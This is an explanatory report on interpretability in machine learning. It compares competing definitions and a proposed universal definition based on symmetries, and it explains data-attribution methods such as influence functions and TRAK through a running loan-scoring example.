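# Defining interpretability by data, model and information, and comparing explanation methods

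## What interpretability means and where people look for it

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which people can understand a model fitted to data: what patterns it holds, how it turns inputs into outputs, or why it gave a particular output. The research field is often called explainable AI. People mostly want interpretability when a record of accurate predictions is not enough to decide whether to rely on a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced this demand to a mismatch between the goal a model is trained towards, usually accurate prediction on data held back for testing, and the consequences that matter once an organisation uses it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, argued that the need arises when a problem has been stated incompletely. For instance, a lender may want a fair model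 for approving loans but be unable to capture fairness fully in a formula. An explanation can help someone notice what the formula left out.

### A lender's scoring model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its records of past borrowers list facts about each person, such as income, level of debt, number of late payments and average age of accounts, and whether the person repaid. The facts about the person are the *features*, and each past borrower, together with the outcome, is a *training example*. The lender's developers choose a general form for the model, such as a weighted sum of the features, without setting the weights. A training procedure then adjusts these weights, the model's *parameters*, until the model's scores fit the recorded outcomes well. After that, the parameters stay fixed. The model computes a score from a new applicant's features,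 and the lender uses this score, called the model's *prediction* or more generally its *output*, to decide whether to approve the loan.

Real credit scoring has looked much like this. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

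The lender could instead have picked a neural network, in which many layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. The network might predict better, but it may have millions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own, and its size is most of what makes it hard to understand. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given its parameters. By that definition, Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are the same kind of object, though they differ in size and form.

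Researchers throughout the field therefore distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability. A model is *intrinsically* interpretable if its design lets people understand it. Christoph Molnar's online textbook, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, gives short decision trees and sparse linear models as examples. *Post-hoc* interpretability comes from a separate procedure that an analyst runs after training. Analysts can also run post-hoc procedures on intrinsically interpretable models such as short decision trees. However, Lipton pointed out that a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough features, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

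Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a lender rejected a particular loan application. A *global* explanation concerns patterns in the model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who give the loan example, suggest that local explanations suit someone who needs a justification for a specific decision, while global ones suit a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias.

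### What explanation methods produce

An *explanation method* is any procedure that produces an account of a model or one of its outputs. Several large families of methods assign scores. *Feature attribution* scores each input feature by its contribution to an output. It might show a rejected loan applicant that late payments affected the decision a lot and income very little. *Data attribution* scores the training examples, and here it identifies the past borrowers whose records most influenced the applicant's result. *Component attribution* scores the internal parts of the model, such as single units or whole layers of a network.

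The simplest versions of all three kinds of attribution change one thing and measure how the output changes. An analyst can blank out the applicant's late payments and run the model again. The analyst can also remove one past borrower from the records, retrain the model and rescore the same applicant, or disturb one unit inside the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that separate research communities developed the three kinds with largely the same techniques, and that the kinds differ mainly in what they score.

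A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output, without giving any scores. For example, it might say that the lender would have offered you the loan if your income had been higher by a certain amount. *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package for generating these explanations, says their appeal is that even non-experts can follow a suggested change. The same paper warns that most methods for generating counterfactuals ignore causal relationships. A suggestion may therefore change one feature while holding fixed another that would in reality change with it.

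A feature score and a counterfactual can convey different facts about a prediction. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, compared the two by restricting which features a counterfactual could alter. The features that LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient to explain a prediction. An applicant who is told that late payments counted most against her might therefore still not know what to change.

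### Four definitions and what each points at

People use "interpretability" for very different products, so definitions are the obvious place to start. Four early ones are the most useful to compare, and they refer to different objects.

Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable although the word had no formal technical meaning. He concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and sorted the existing uses into two groups. *Transparency* concerns how the model works, while *post-hoc explanation* covers whatever else a person can learn from the model, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. He illustrated the difference with people: a loan officer can give helpful reasons for a decision, though nobody supposes that the reasons describe what the officer's brain computed.

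Doshi-Velez and Kim started from a dictionary and defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, "in understandable terms to a human". The definition doesn't specify what the person sees, which could be the model's weights, a similar past borrower or a sentence of plain English. They deliberately left it to experiment to determine whether the person understands it. They complained that evaluation in the field rested largely on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted evidence instead.

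*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology know about explanation, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This definition concerns a decision and its cause, and it treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so one model can be more interpretable than another. It also excludes justifications, which people often accept as explanations. A letter arguing that refusing the loan was prudent is a justification in Miller's terms, because it gives reasons to think the decision was good but may have no connection with how the model produced the score.

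Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) gave the widest definition in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*. They defined the field as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. The relationships in the data and those the model has learned can differ if the model fits badly. For example, late payments might go with default among the lender's borrowers even though the model's score does not depend on them. Murdoch and colleagues therefore distinguish *predictive accuracy*, which is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well an interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned.

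In a January 2019 preprint, *Interpretable machine learning*, the same five researchers defined the field only by relationships contained in data. By the published version in October, they had added the clause about what the model has learned, while leaving much of the surrounding text unchanged. Since one team changed what its definition covered between drafts, it is unsurprising that different teams disagree about what to include.

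### Interpretability and explainability

Terminology is a second source of confusion. Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Murdoch and colleagues use a single term to cover explainable, intelligible and transparent machine learning. Molnar's textbook, in the chapter *Interpretability*, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably and reserves "explanation" for accounts of individual predictions. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish the meanings of the two words but say they will use them loosely, as is common practice.

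Other writers distinguish interpretability from explainability but disagree on how. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability is about a model's structure, and explainability is about whether one can connect that structure with existing knowledge of the subject. Broniatowski (2021) nearly reverses the two terms in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He says an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, and an interpretation gives the output's meaning in context. In his example of a "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. He also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for whom an interpretable model is one whose form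 obeys useful constraints, while explainability involves building a second model afterwards to account for an opaque one. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) instead describes interpretability as giving insight into the data and explainability as giving insight into the model.

Practitioners also disagree about the terms. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and universities considered them interchangeable. Ten agreed that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. The sample is small and comes from one branch of the field, but the disagreement is consistent with a 2026 survey, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, which still found no formal definition of either term.

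Researchers who distinguish interpretability from explainability disagree about where the difference lies, so the distinction is uninformative unless the writer defines it. Stating what is to be understood is clearer than relying on the choice of word. This report uses *interpretability* for both terms and *explanation* for the account that an explanation method produces.

### Three axes

The objects fall under three headings, each with its own question. The *data axis* covers what a method needs or reveals about input features and training examples, and the question is whether people can understand the data. The *model axis* covers what the method needs or reveals about the trained model, either its input-output behaviour or its internal mechanism, and the question is whether people can understand the model. The *information axis* concerns the *recipient* of the explanation, who is a person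 or sometimes a simpler model, and the question is what the recipient learns and can do afterwards.

This split is a way of grouping schemes that recur in the literature, not one author's theory or an agreed standard. The closest published scheme is perhaps in *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations. It defines an explanation's interpretability as the degree to which a recipient can understand it in context. The three kinds of attribution in Zhang and colleagues look similar but divide the field differently. Features and training examples both belong to the data axis, components belong to the model axis, and the recipient is not among the things to score.

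Laid out on the axes, the four definitions overlap less than their shared word suggests.

| Definition | Data | Model | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Only in part: some kinds of transparency require readable inputs | How the model works | Whatever else a person can usefully learn from it |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Left open | Left open | Terms that a human can understand |
| Miller | Not mentioned | The cause of a decision | An observer's degree of understanding |
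| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships contained in the data | Relationships the model has learned | Insight for a particular audience |

A definition of interpretability may leave out the data, model or information axis, but an explanation method involves all three, so it is a mistake to classify a method under only one. Zhong's breakdown of SHAP illustrates this, even though SHAP looks like a data method because it scores features. On the data axis, the features must mean something to people, and the analyst must choose a background population of borrowers to compare the applicant with. On the model axis, the general version needs only the model's outputs, while a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of a decision tree. On the information axis, the scores reach somebody as a ranked list, a bar chart or a sentence. Zhong stresses that whether that person understands them is a separate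 question that only observation can answer.

A counterfactual for the same applicant differs on all three. It requires knowing which features she can change, since she can pay down a debt but cannot make her accounts older overnight. The search for a change that would win approval may need only the model's outputs. She receives a possible route to a loan, provided the suggested change is feasible; Zhong notes that an analyst can document every step of such a search and still lack evidence of feasibility. A component attribution of her refusal would score units inside the network and reveal almost nothing about her features. She could do little with it, though an engineer looking for a fault might find it very useful.

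## Whether a working definition can do without a universal one

A universal definition of interpretability would hold for every model and every person, so anyone could use it to compare explanation methods. Some researchers think no such definition is possible, while others have recently tried to write one. The alternative is a *working definition*, adopted for a stated purpose and precise enough that two people applying it reach the same verdict.

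### The denial and its reasons

*Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Murphy, 2023), a graduate textbook, states that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Kevin Murphy may not have written the sentence himself. He thanks Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, among others, for helping to write parts of the book. He doesn't specify which parts, but the chapter on interpretability is the obvious one for them. If they wrote it, the denial comes from the two researchers who had called for a rigorous science of interpretability in 2017. The two positions are compatible, because the chapter separates computational checks of whether a method has some desired property from user studies of whether it helps someone with a task, and researchers can do both without agreeing on what interpretability is in general.

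Philosophers of science have likewise proposed several accounts of explanation. In the 1940s, Carl Hempel proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature. Wesley Salmon later proposed that it means tracing the event's causes, and others that it means bringing many facts under a few patterns. In pragmatic theories, such as the one Bas van Fraassen published in 1980, what counts as a good explanation depends on the context in which someone asks for it. Kim (2021) retold this history in a keynote talk, *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, and doubted that anyone would "find a single best model of explanation without context".

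Part of the context is who is asking. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They distinguished six roles, all of which apply to people involved with the lender's scoring model. Its developers are the *creators*. The clerk who enters an application is an *operator*, and the loan officer who acts on the score is an *executor*. The applicant is a *decision-subject*, the past borrowers in the training records are *data-subjects*, and an auditor is an *examiner*. A diagram of the network's units might be all that a developer needs but mean nothing to people in the other five roles. Even for one person, the answer can change with the task. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accordingly treats opacity as dependent on audience, purpose and field of application.

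People also want interpretability for conflicting reasons. Lipton found their motives "diverse and occasionally discordant". A loan applicant wants to know what she could change to raise her score, but the lender may not want to tell her, because some changes raise a score without making the borrower more likely to repay. For example, she can lower the share of her available credit that she uses by getting a higher limit, without spending less. An explanation detailed enough for the auditor may therefore reveal more than the lender wants the applicant to know, and may also be too long for her. No single ranking of explanation methods could satisfy all three, even if they understood every explanation equally well.

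### Krishnan's case for pursuing the aims directly

If people want interpretability for different reasons, perhaps they should discuss those reasons instead. Krishnan (2020) argued roughly this in *Against Interpretability*, disputing the common view that machine learning has a "black box problem" because nobody can interpret opaque models.

Krishnan first considered the claim that a model is interpretable if its users can understand it. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this doesn't clarify what "understandable" means. Without a better account, she argued, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, captures the concept. She then turned to why people want interpretability. Often it is a means to a further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to reach that end. People who call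 the lack of interpretability the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem, and so overlook the other solutions.

The lender could follow this advice by comparing approval rates and errors for men and women to find out whether its model treats them differently, without examining the model's internals. *EIS II*, a blog post on AI safety, reaches a similar view through a story about Alice and Bob, who tackle the same fault in a model. Alice's approach is clever and would make a good paper, but Bob's simple one works better. The post concludes that interpretability is a means to an end and should not automatically be preferred to other tools.

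Other philosophers have tried to clarify the concept instead of giving it up. *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), a review of philosophical work on the subject, treats clarifying basic concepts as a normal part of philosophy and divides the topic into smaller questions, such as why opacity is a problem and what somebody needs to understand. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposed distinguishing kinds of interpretability by the part of machine learning we want to explain and the part we use to explain it. An analyst might explain an applicant's score by the applicant's own features or by the past borrowers whose data influenced the model, and Räz's scheme would count these as different kinds of interpretability. These narrower concepts can be precise even if "interpretability" on its own is not.

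In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote starts from the aims, as Krishnan does, but still finds a problem with opacity. Writing about medicine, he argues that opacity matters insofar as it may undermine two purposes: ensuring that a model works on new patients, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. He weighs explanation methods against two alternatives, designing interpretable models from the start and relying on evidence that a model performs reliably. Such evidence fits Krishnan's advice and bears directly on whether a model works on new patients, but it seems less adequate for joint decisions. A doctor deciding whether to overrule the model about one patient may need to know something about that prediction that the model's average success doesn't show.

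Direct tests are also limited because testers find only what they think to test for, which follows from Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompletely stated problems. A lender that checks its approvals by sex and age will not discover that the model penalises people who have recently moved house. In science, understanding can also be the aim itself. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery in physics requires a highly interpretable model, because otherwise physicists cannot check the result or say what they have found.

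Krishnan's objection is still a good reason why anyone who demands an interpretable model should say what the interpretability is for and consider whether a direct test would serve that purpose better. This requirement falls far short of abandoning the concept, and a working definition can meet it.

### An attempt at a universal definition

Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave the most ambitious reply to Murphy's denial. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), they complained that existing definitions give no guidance on how to build an interpretable model. They proposed that a model is interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning reaches the same results as the model from the same inputs. Their workshop paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) expanded this condition into four.

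In mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that preserves some structure, as a quarter turn preserves the shape of a square. Each of the four conditions requires something to be preserved under a transformation, such as a translation from the model's terms into a person's.

**Inference equivariance** requires that the user can correctly predict the model's outputs. The model and the user represent things differently, so a translation has to connect the two representations. Suppose a loan officer is considering an applicant whose record shows four late payments and debts at 70% of income.

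| | Input | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's terms | Late payments = 4, debt ratio = 0.7 | The model computes | Score = 0.31 |
| In the officer's terms | Often late, heavily in debt | The officer reasons | Refuse |

Two routes lead from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The officer can translate the input into her own terms and then predict the decision. Or she can let the model compute its score and then translate the score, knowing that the lender refuses anyone below 0.5. If both routes lead to "refuse", the diagram *commutes* for this applicant. With *m* for the model, *h* for the officer's reasoning and τ for the translation, the condition is that *h*(τ(*x*)) = τ(*m*(*x*)) for every possible input *x*. In 2025 Barbiero and colleagues allowed for degrees of interpretability, so a model is partially interpretable to the officer if the two routes give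 the same result for only some inputs.

**Information invariance** requires the model to keep only the input information that matters for its task. If an application form has a hundred fields and the score depends on ten facts drawn from them, the officer can work with the ten. Formally, a summary *Z* replaces the full input *X*, and *X* must provide no further information about the output *Y* once *Z* is known, written *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) = 0. The summary must also contain much less information than the input. In an image classifier, for example, it should drop details such as the brightness of a single pixel.

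**Concept-closure invariance** requires that the model's variables mean the same as the user's. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that all the objects fit. A translation is sound if the new words refer to the same objects. Translating "black" into French as "noir" is sound, but translating it as "un" is not. The lender could fail this condition without noticing if its model counts as "in arrears" anyone who was ever a day late, while the officer uses the phrase for people three months behind.

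The condition also rules out an easy way to meet the first one. If the officer translated every score as "a decision", she could predict "a decision" each time and always be right. That translation lumps approved and refused applicants together, so it doesn't keep the objects the same.

**Structural invariance** requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 or 0, and gives a high score only if exactly one is true. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot reproduce this rule. Each fact alone must raise the score, so both weights must be positive, but then the sum is highest when both facts are true, and the score should be low in that case. A researcher who can also reason about a correction that applies when both facts are true can reproduce the rule exactly, so the model meets the condition for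 the researcher but not for the student.

Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that these four conditions are enough. They also suggest that the many virtues listed in the literature derive from these conditions. For instance, they treat sparsity (using few features or parameters) as one way to achieve information invariance and, for some users, also as a structural property that makes a model easier to reason about.

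### Testing the symmetries

The proposal improves on informal definitions by separating the reasons a person might fail to understand a model, so a designer can respond differently to each. For example, if the officer's concepts differ from those used in the model, she needs different variables, and simplifying the arithmetic will not help.

The claim by Barbiero and colleagues that inference equivariance subsumes earlier definitions, including those of Miller and of Murdoch and colleagues, is weaker. Miller's definition concerns the cause of a decision, but an officer might predict every refusal from a rule of thumb unrelated to what the network computes. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this gap, calling the ability to predict essential but "not enough". Murdoch and colleagues also included relationships contained in the data, which the diagram does not represent.

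A more serious difficulty is that the fourth condition compares the model with the class of mental models the user can reason with, and the paper describes the properties of that class as "assumed to be given". For the imaginary student, one can simply write the class down. Nobody has such a list for an actual loan officer, and to get one a researcher would have to study how she reasons, which is most of what one wanted to know. Saying that she can handle linear models would not be enough, because a weighted sum of five hundred features is linear and no one can compute it in their head. The definition can include a limit on the number of features, but then someone has to find out how many she can handle. The definition also requires the summary to be "much" smaller than the input but sets no threshold, so two people could apply it to the same model and disagree.

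Checking the conditions is also hard. Being certain that the two routes always agree would require trying every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Both papers say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the usual estimate is around 10^80 atoms. An image would need to be about 17 by 17 pixels to have that many versions. Trying every input is still impractical, because a computer checking a billion versions of the smaller image per second would need about 40 trillion years.

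Barbiero and colleagues answer this by compressing the input first. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the output, a complete table has only 2^10 = 1,024 rows, which is easy to check. They prove that this shortcut requires both a compressed description that loses nothing relevant and a sound translation for every concept. But the checker still has to establish that the model assigns the concepts correctly. An officer may see how "unstable income" lowers a score without knowing how the model decided that this applicant's income was unstable. They note that developers usually fit the model's concepts to a set of reference concepts. Agreement on a sample doesn't show that the two sets will agree on unseen cases, and the same objection applied to checking the original model on a sample.

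Barbiero and colleagues also use these conditions to disqualify ordinary feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP, because it works with the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a smaller summary of everything relevant. They reject decision trees that work on individual pixels because a pixel is not a concept people use. They reject sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's internal activity into more readable parts, because these lack a well-defined structure.

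For feature attribution, at least, whether the exclusion is right depends on what one wants to know. A list of scores doesn't let the officer predict the model's response to every possible applicant, so it is right to exclude attribution if the goal is to understand the whole model. The rejected applicant asked only what counted against her. If the lender's model has ten features with familiar names, the original inputs are already short and readable, and the complaint about pixels hardly applies. Also, the symmetries define interpretable *models*, whereas attribution is a method for explaining models, including ones that nobody would call interpretable.

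### Whether the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction between Murphy's denial and Barbiero's definition comes from the word "universal". One can say in general terms what it means for a shoe to fit, even though whether a particular shoe fits depends on the foot. Likewise, a definition of interpretability can have the same form for everyone but leave the user and the task to be specified. Barbiero and colleagues make this point in their reply to Murphy. Three of their four conditions refer to a human user, so they accept that verdicts differ between people and claim only that the form is universal.

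Because audiences vary, no definition of interpretability can give the same answer for everybody. Barbiero and colleagues never claimed that one could, and a mathematical definition may still be possible.

Nobody yet knows how to measure the set of models a person can reason with, so the general form of the definition is of limited use without a good deal of empirical work. It is also doubtful that one form serves every purpose. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year doesn't need to predict the model's outputs for other people, and a scientist may care more about patterns in the data than about the model. Barbiero and colleagues reply to worries about missing properties by saying that researchers can add symmetries or refine the present ones. That is a sensible research programme, but it means the list of symmetries may never be final.

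The claim that interpretability has no universal definition seems right about definitions that would settle particular cases by themselves, but too strong about general forms. The difference matters little to someone comparing explanation methods today. To apply a general form, she would have to specify the user, the task and the standard of success, which would give her a working definition.

### Stipulated definitions in use

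Researchers already work this way, sometimes openly. In a November talk, Gambhir (2025) introduced his definitions with the words "I will simply assert the following" and added that whether they were good was worth discussing. The 2026 physics review he wrote with Lucie-Smith and Thaler also leaves open whether its definitions are good, but uses them anyway.

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability by a model's structure alone and call it "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". In their example, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its true value or equals one, because anyone can see from the formula how the force depends on mass and distance. They allow an exception for special values such as zero, which can make a model simpler. By this definition, the lender's weighted sum would be as interpretable with absurd weights as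 with sensible ones. Renaming its columns from "income" and "late payments" to "V17" and "V18" would make no difference either.

The definition thus leaves out most of the data axis, which affects which models count as interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues rank simple decision trees among the more interpretable models because one can follow how each input leads to the output. Since they set the data aside, a small tree that works on pixels should rank as highly as one that works on incomes. Barbiero and colleagues call the tree on pixels uninterpretable. Neither group is mistaken, because they apply different tests. Gambhir and colleagues ask whether someone can follow the steps, which is possible with a small tree on pixels. Barbiero and colleagues ask whether the steps are in terms that people use, and pixels are not.

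A definition of interpretability based on a model's structure can be independent of data and still depend on who is judging the model and whether they have access to it. Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability as subjective and user-defined, and warn readers not to take their ranking "as gospel". They rank proprietary models lowest, however simple, because users cannot see the function or learn how it was fitted. If a lender kept a ten-term sum secret, the model would then be very interpretable to its developers but not at all interpretable to the lender's applicants.

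Other stipulated definitions serve different purposes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. They require its explanations to concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. They don't require that a loan applicant be able to follow the result, and their purpose doesn't call for it.

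Standards bodies have to accommodate many purposes. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification, covers explainability and interpretability together. It describes methods according to the objectives of stakeholders such as policy makers, industry and end users, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives over a system's life. An organisation that follows it has to identify who wants an explanation, and for what purpose, before choosing a method.

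### What a working definition must fix

These cases suggest that a working definition has to specify four things. The *object* is what someone is to understand, which may be a set of training data, a whole model, one of its parts or a single output. The *question* is what the person wants to know about the object. The *recipient* is the person who receives the explanation, with their actual knowledge and access. The *test* is an observation that would show whether the explanation has succeeded, including how well the recipient must do. Existing definitions specify these to different extents.

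| Definition | Object | Question | Recipient | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbiero and colleagues | A whole model | Can the user predict its outputs and reason about them? | A user whose mental models are already known | Four symmetries, with some thresholds left open |
| Gambhir and colleagues | The form of a model | Can someone compute, approximate or describe it? | The model's designer or user | The judgement of that person |
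| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A neural network | What causes its behaviour? | Left open | How well the explanation fits the network |

The lender could fill in all four for its loan officers. The object is the scoring model, and the question is which applicants it will approve. The recipients are officers who have had an hour's training with a one-page summary of the model, and the test is whether they correctly predict its decisions on 100 new applications. The lender would need to set the pass mark carefully, because if the model approves 85 of the 100, an officer who has learned nothing can score 85 by predicting approval every time. The lender could improve the test by also having officers make predictions without the summary and comparing the two results. The δ-interpretability measure makes a similar comparison by dividing a recipient's error after receiving information by the error before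 it.

The lender would write a different definition for a rejected applicant. The object is one decision, and the question is what she could change to get a loan within a year. She knows her own finances but nothing about statistics. The test is whether she can name a change within her power, and whether the model approves her when the lender reruns it with that change.

A counterfactual explanation could pass the applicant's test and be almost useless to the officers, since knowing what would have changed one decision is a poor guide to others. A one-page summary of the model's weights could pass the officers' test and be almost useless to the applicant. Someone who asked only which explanation was more interpretable could not choose between them. Once the lender has written down both definitions, its staff can run the two tests and should agree on the results, even if they still disagree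 about what interpretability is.

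## Data: readable features and the influence of training examples

The lender's one-page summary of weights helps loan officers only if they know what each weight applies to. Data can be called interpretable if people can attach a meaning to the features, or if people can trace an output back to particular training examples. A lender's data can easily be interpretable in the first sense but not the second. The lender may give every column a plain English name and still not know which past borrowers' records led its model to give lower scores to people with new accounts.

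### Features that people can read

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argued that models are only as interpretable as their features. They drew on projects in five fields, and their clearest case comes from child welfare, where screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. A model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on a weighted sum of more than 400 features. Textbooks call this kind of model intrinsically interpretable. The researchers showed the screeners how much each feature had contributed to the score.

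Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The features met most definitions of a readable feature, because people had picked them by hand and described them in English. But one was described as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another recorded that two parents had no date of birth on file. The explanation showed this lowering the risk considerably, and one expert could not imagine how it would protect a child.

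Better wording would fix the first feature. The second is already clear, but the expert didn't see why it should matter. It may reflect how staff keep records, but dropping it from the explanation would only hide the fact that the model uses it.

Zytek and colleagues replaced the term "interpretable" with a list of properties, which they illustrated with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed. Horsepower is *readable* because people know the word, *understandable* because they can reason about the quantity, and *meaningful* because they have reason to expect a link with speed. Horsepower rescaled to suit the training procedure is still readable, but few people can reason in the new units. Colour is understandable but not meaningful. A calculated feature called "x12" has none of these properties, even though it predicts speed well. An explanation that ranks x12 first could describe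 the model accurately without helping a driver understand the prediction.

Preparing data to help a model learn often makes its features harder to read. If the lender rescales late payments so that the average borrower has a value of 0, an applicant with four late payments might have a value of 2.1. A chart showing that 2.1 counted against her would not mean much to her. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before showing an explanation. They also recommend marking values that the developers filled in for missing data, since satellite engineers in one of their projects mistook filled-in readings for real ones.

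How much to condense features depends on who will use them. The child welfare screeners had too many numbers to look at, so Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up the separate counts of abuse referrals. Heart surgeons, however, found a full pulse recording more useful than an average. These examples come mostly from one group's experience with tables of data, and there is little other evidence. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found that 30 defined them. Only one had measured the interpretability of features in a user study, which gave 35 people each feature's formula and asked them to calculate its value on new data.

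### Leaving out one example at a time

Readable features don't show how each training example affected the model's weights. The most direct way to find out is *leave-one-out retraining*. The lender removes one past borrower from the training data, retrains the model, and measures the change in an applicant's score, which is that borrower's influence on her result. Doing this for 100,000 past borrowers takes 100,000 more training runs, which is tedious for a small logistic regression and infeasible for a large language model.

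Removing one record at a time can also mislead. If two borrowers have nearly identical records, removing either one changes little because the other is still there, so both look unimportant even if the pair matters a lot. As Zhang and colleagues note, *Data Shapley* deals with such interactions by averaging a record's contribution over every possible subset of the other records. That requires about 2^*n* training runs for *n* records. Neural networks add a further problem. Their starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random, so retraining on the same records would also change the applicant's score somewhat.

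### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates, without retraining, how leaving out a training example would change a model. Statisticians devised it for linear regression, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017.

Give each past borrower *i* a weight *w*ᵢ in training, where 1 means that the record counts fully and 0 means that it is left out. The applicant's score *f* then depends on all these weights. The method finds how fast *f* changes as each weight moves slightly away from 1, and extends that slope in a straight line:

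*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(all weights 1) + Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ) · (*w*ᵢ − 1)

The hard part is the slope ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ, since changing a weight changes the whole course of training. For simple models there is a formula, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give as

influence of *i* = ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*ᵢ(θ̂)

Here θ̂ stands for the trained parameters. *L*ᵢ is the loss on training example *i*, in this case one borrower, and measures the size of the model's error on it. ∇*L*ᵢ lists how that loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around θ̂. Multiplying ∇*L*ᵢ by the inverse of the Hessian, *H*⁻¹, gives a movement of the parameters, which is large where the curve is shallow and small where the other borrowers' data tightly constrain the parameters. ∇*f* lists how the applicant's score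 responds to each parameter, and the superscript ᵀ means that this list is multiplied entry by entry with the parameter movements and the products are added up. Divided by *n*, the result estimates the change in her score if the lender removes borrower *i*. Some versions carry a minus sign because they estimate the effect of giving the borrower slightly more weight, which is the opposite.

The formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it, so that removing a record shifts the minimum only a little. It also assumes that removing a record has the same effect, scaled up, as making it count slightly less. Logistic regression fits these assumptions well, but neural networks fit them badly because their loss has many valleys and developers usually stop training before it reaches the bottom of one. The size of *H* is also a problem,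 since it has a row and a column for every parameter. A network with a billion parameters would need a matrix of 10^18 numbers, so every practical method has to approximate it.

### Datamodels and TRAK

In 2022 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues went back to retraining but used it more systematically. Their *datamodels* approach draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records the output of interest. It then looks for one score βᵢ per training example such that adding up the scores of the examples in a subset *S* predicts the output *f*(*S*) of the model trained on *S*. The scores are those that minimise

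average over subsets of (Σ βᵢ for *i* in *S* − *f*(*S*))² + λ · Σ|βᵢ|

where the second term, whose strength λ the analyst sets, pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. This amounts to an ordinary regression in which the inputs record who was in the training set. Because the scores are fitted to the results of real retraining, they predict such results well. According to Park and colleagues, though, accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

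TRAK, which Park and colleagues proposed as a substitute that needs less computation, treats a neural network as if it were a logistic regression. Instead of the applicant's features, it uses a list of how the network's output for her responds to each of the network's parameters. A random projection shortens this long list while roughly preserving the similarities between examples. Statisticians have a good approximation to leave-one-out for logistic regression, and TRAK applies it to the shortened lists, using only a handful of trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and on a language task, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

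### The linear datamodeling score

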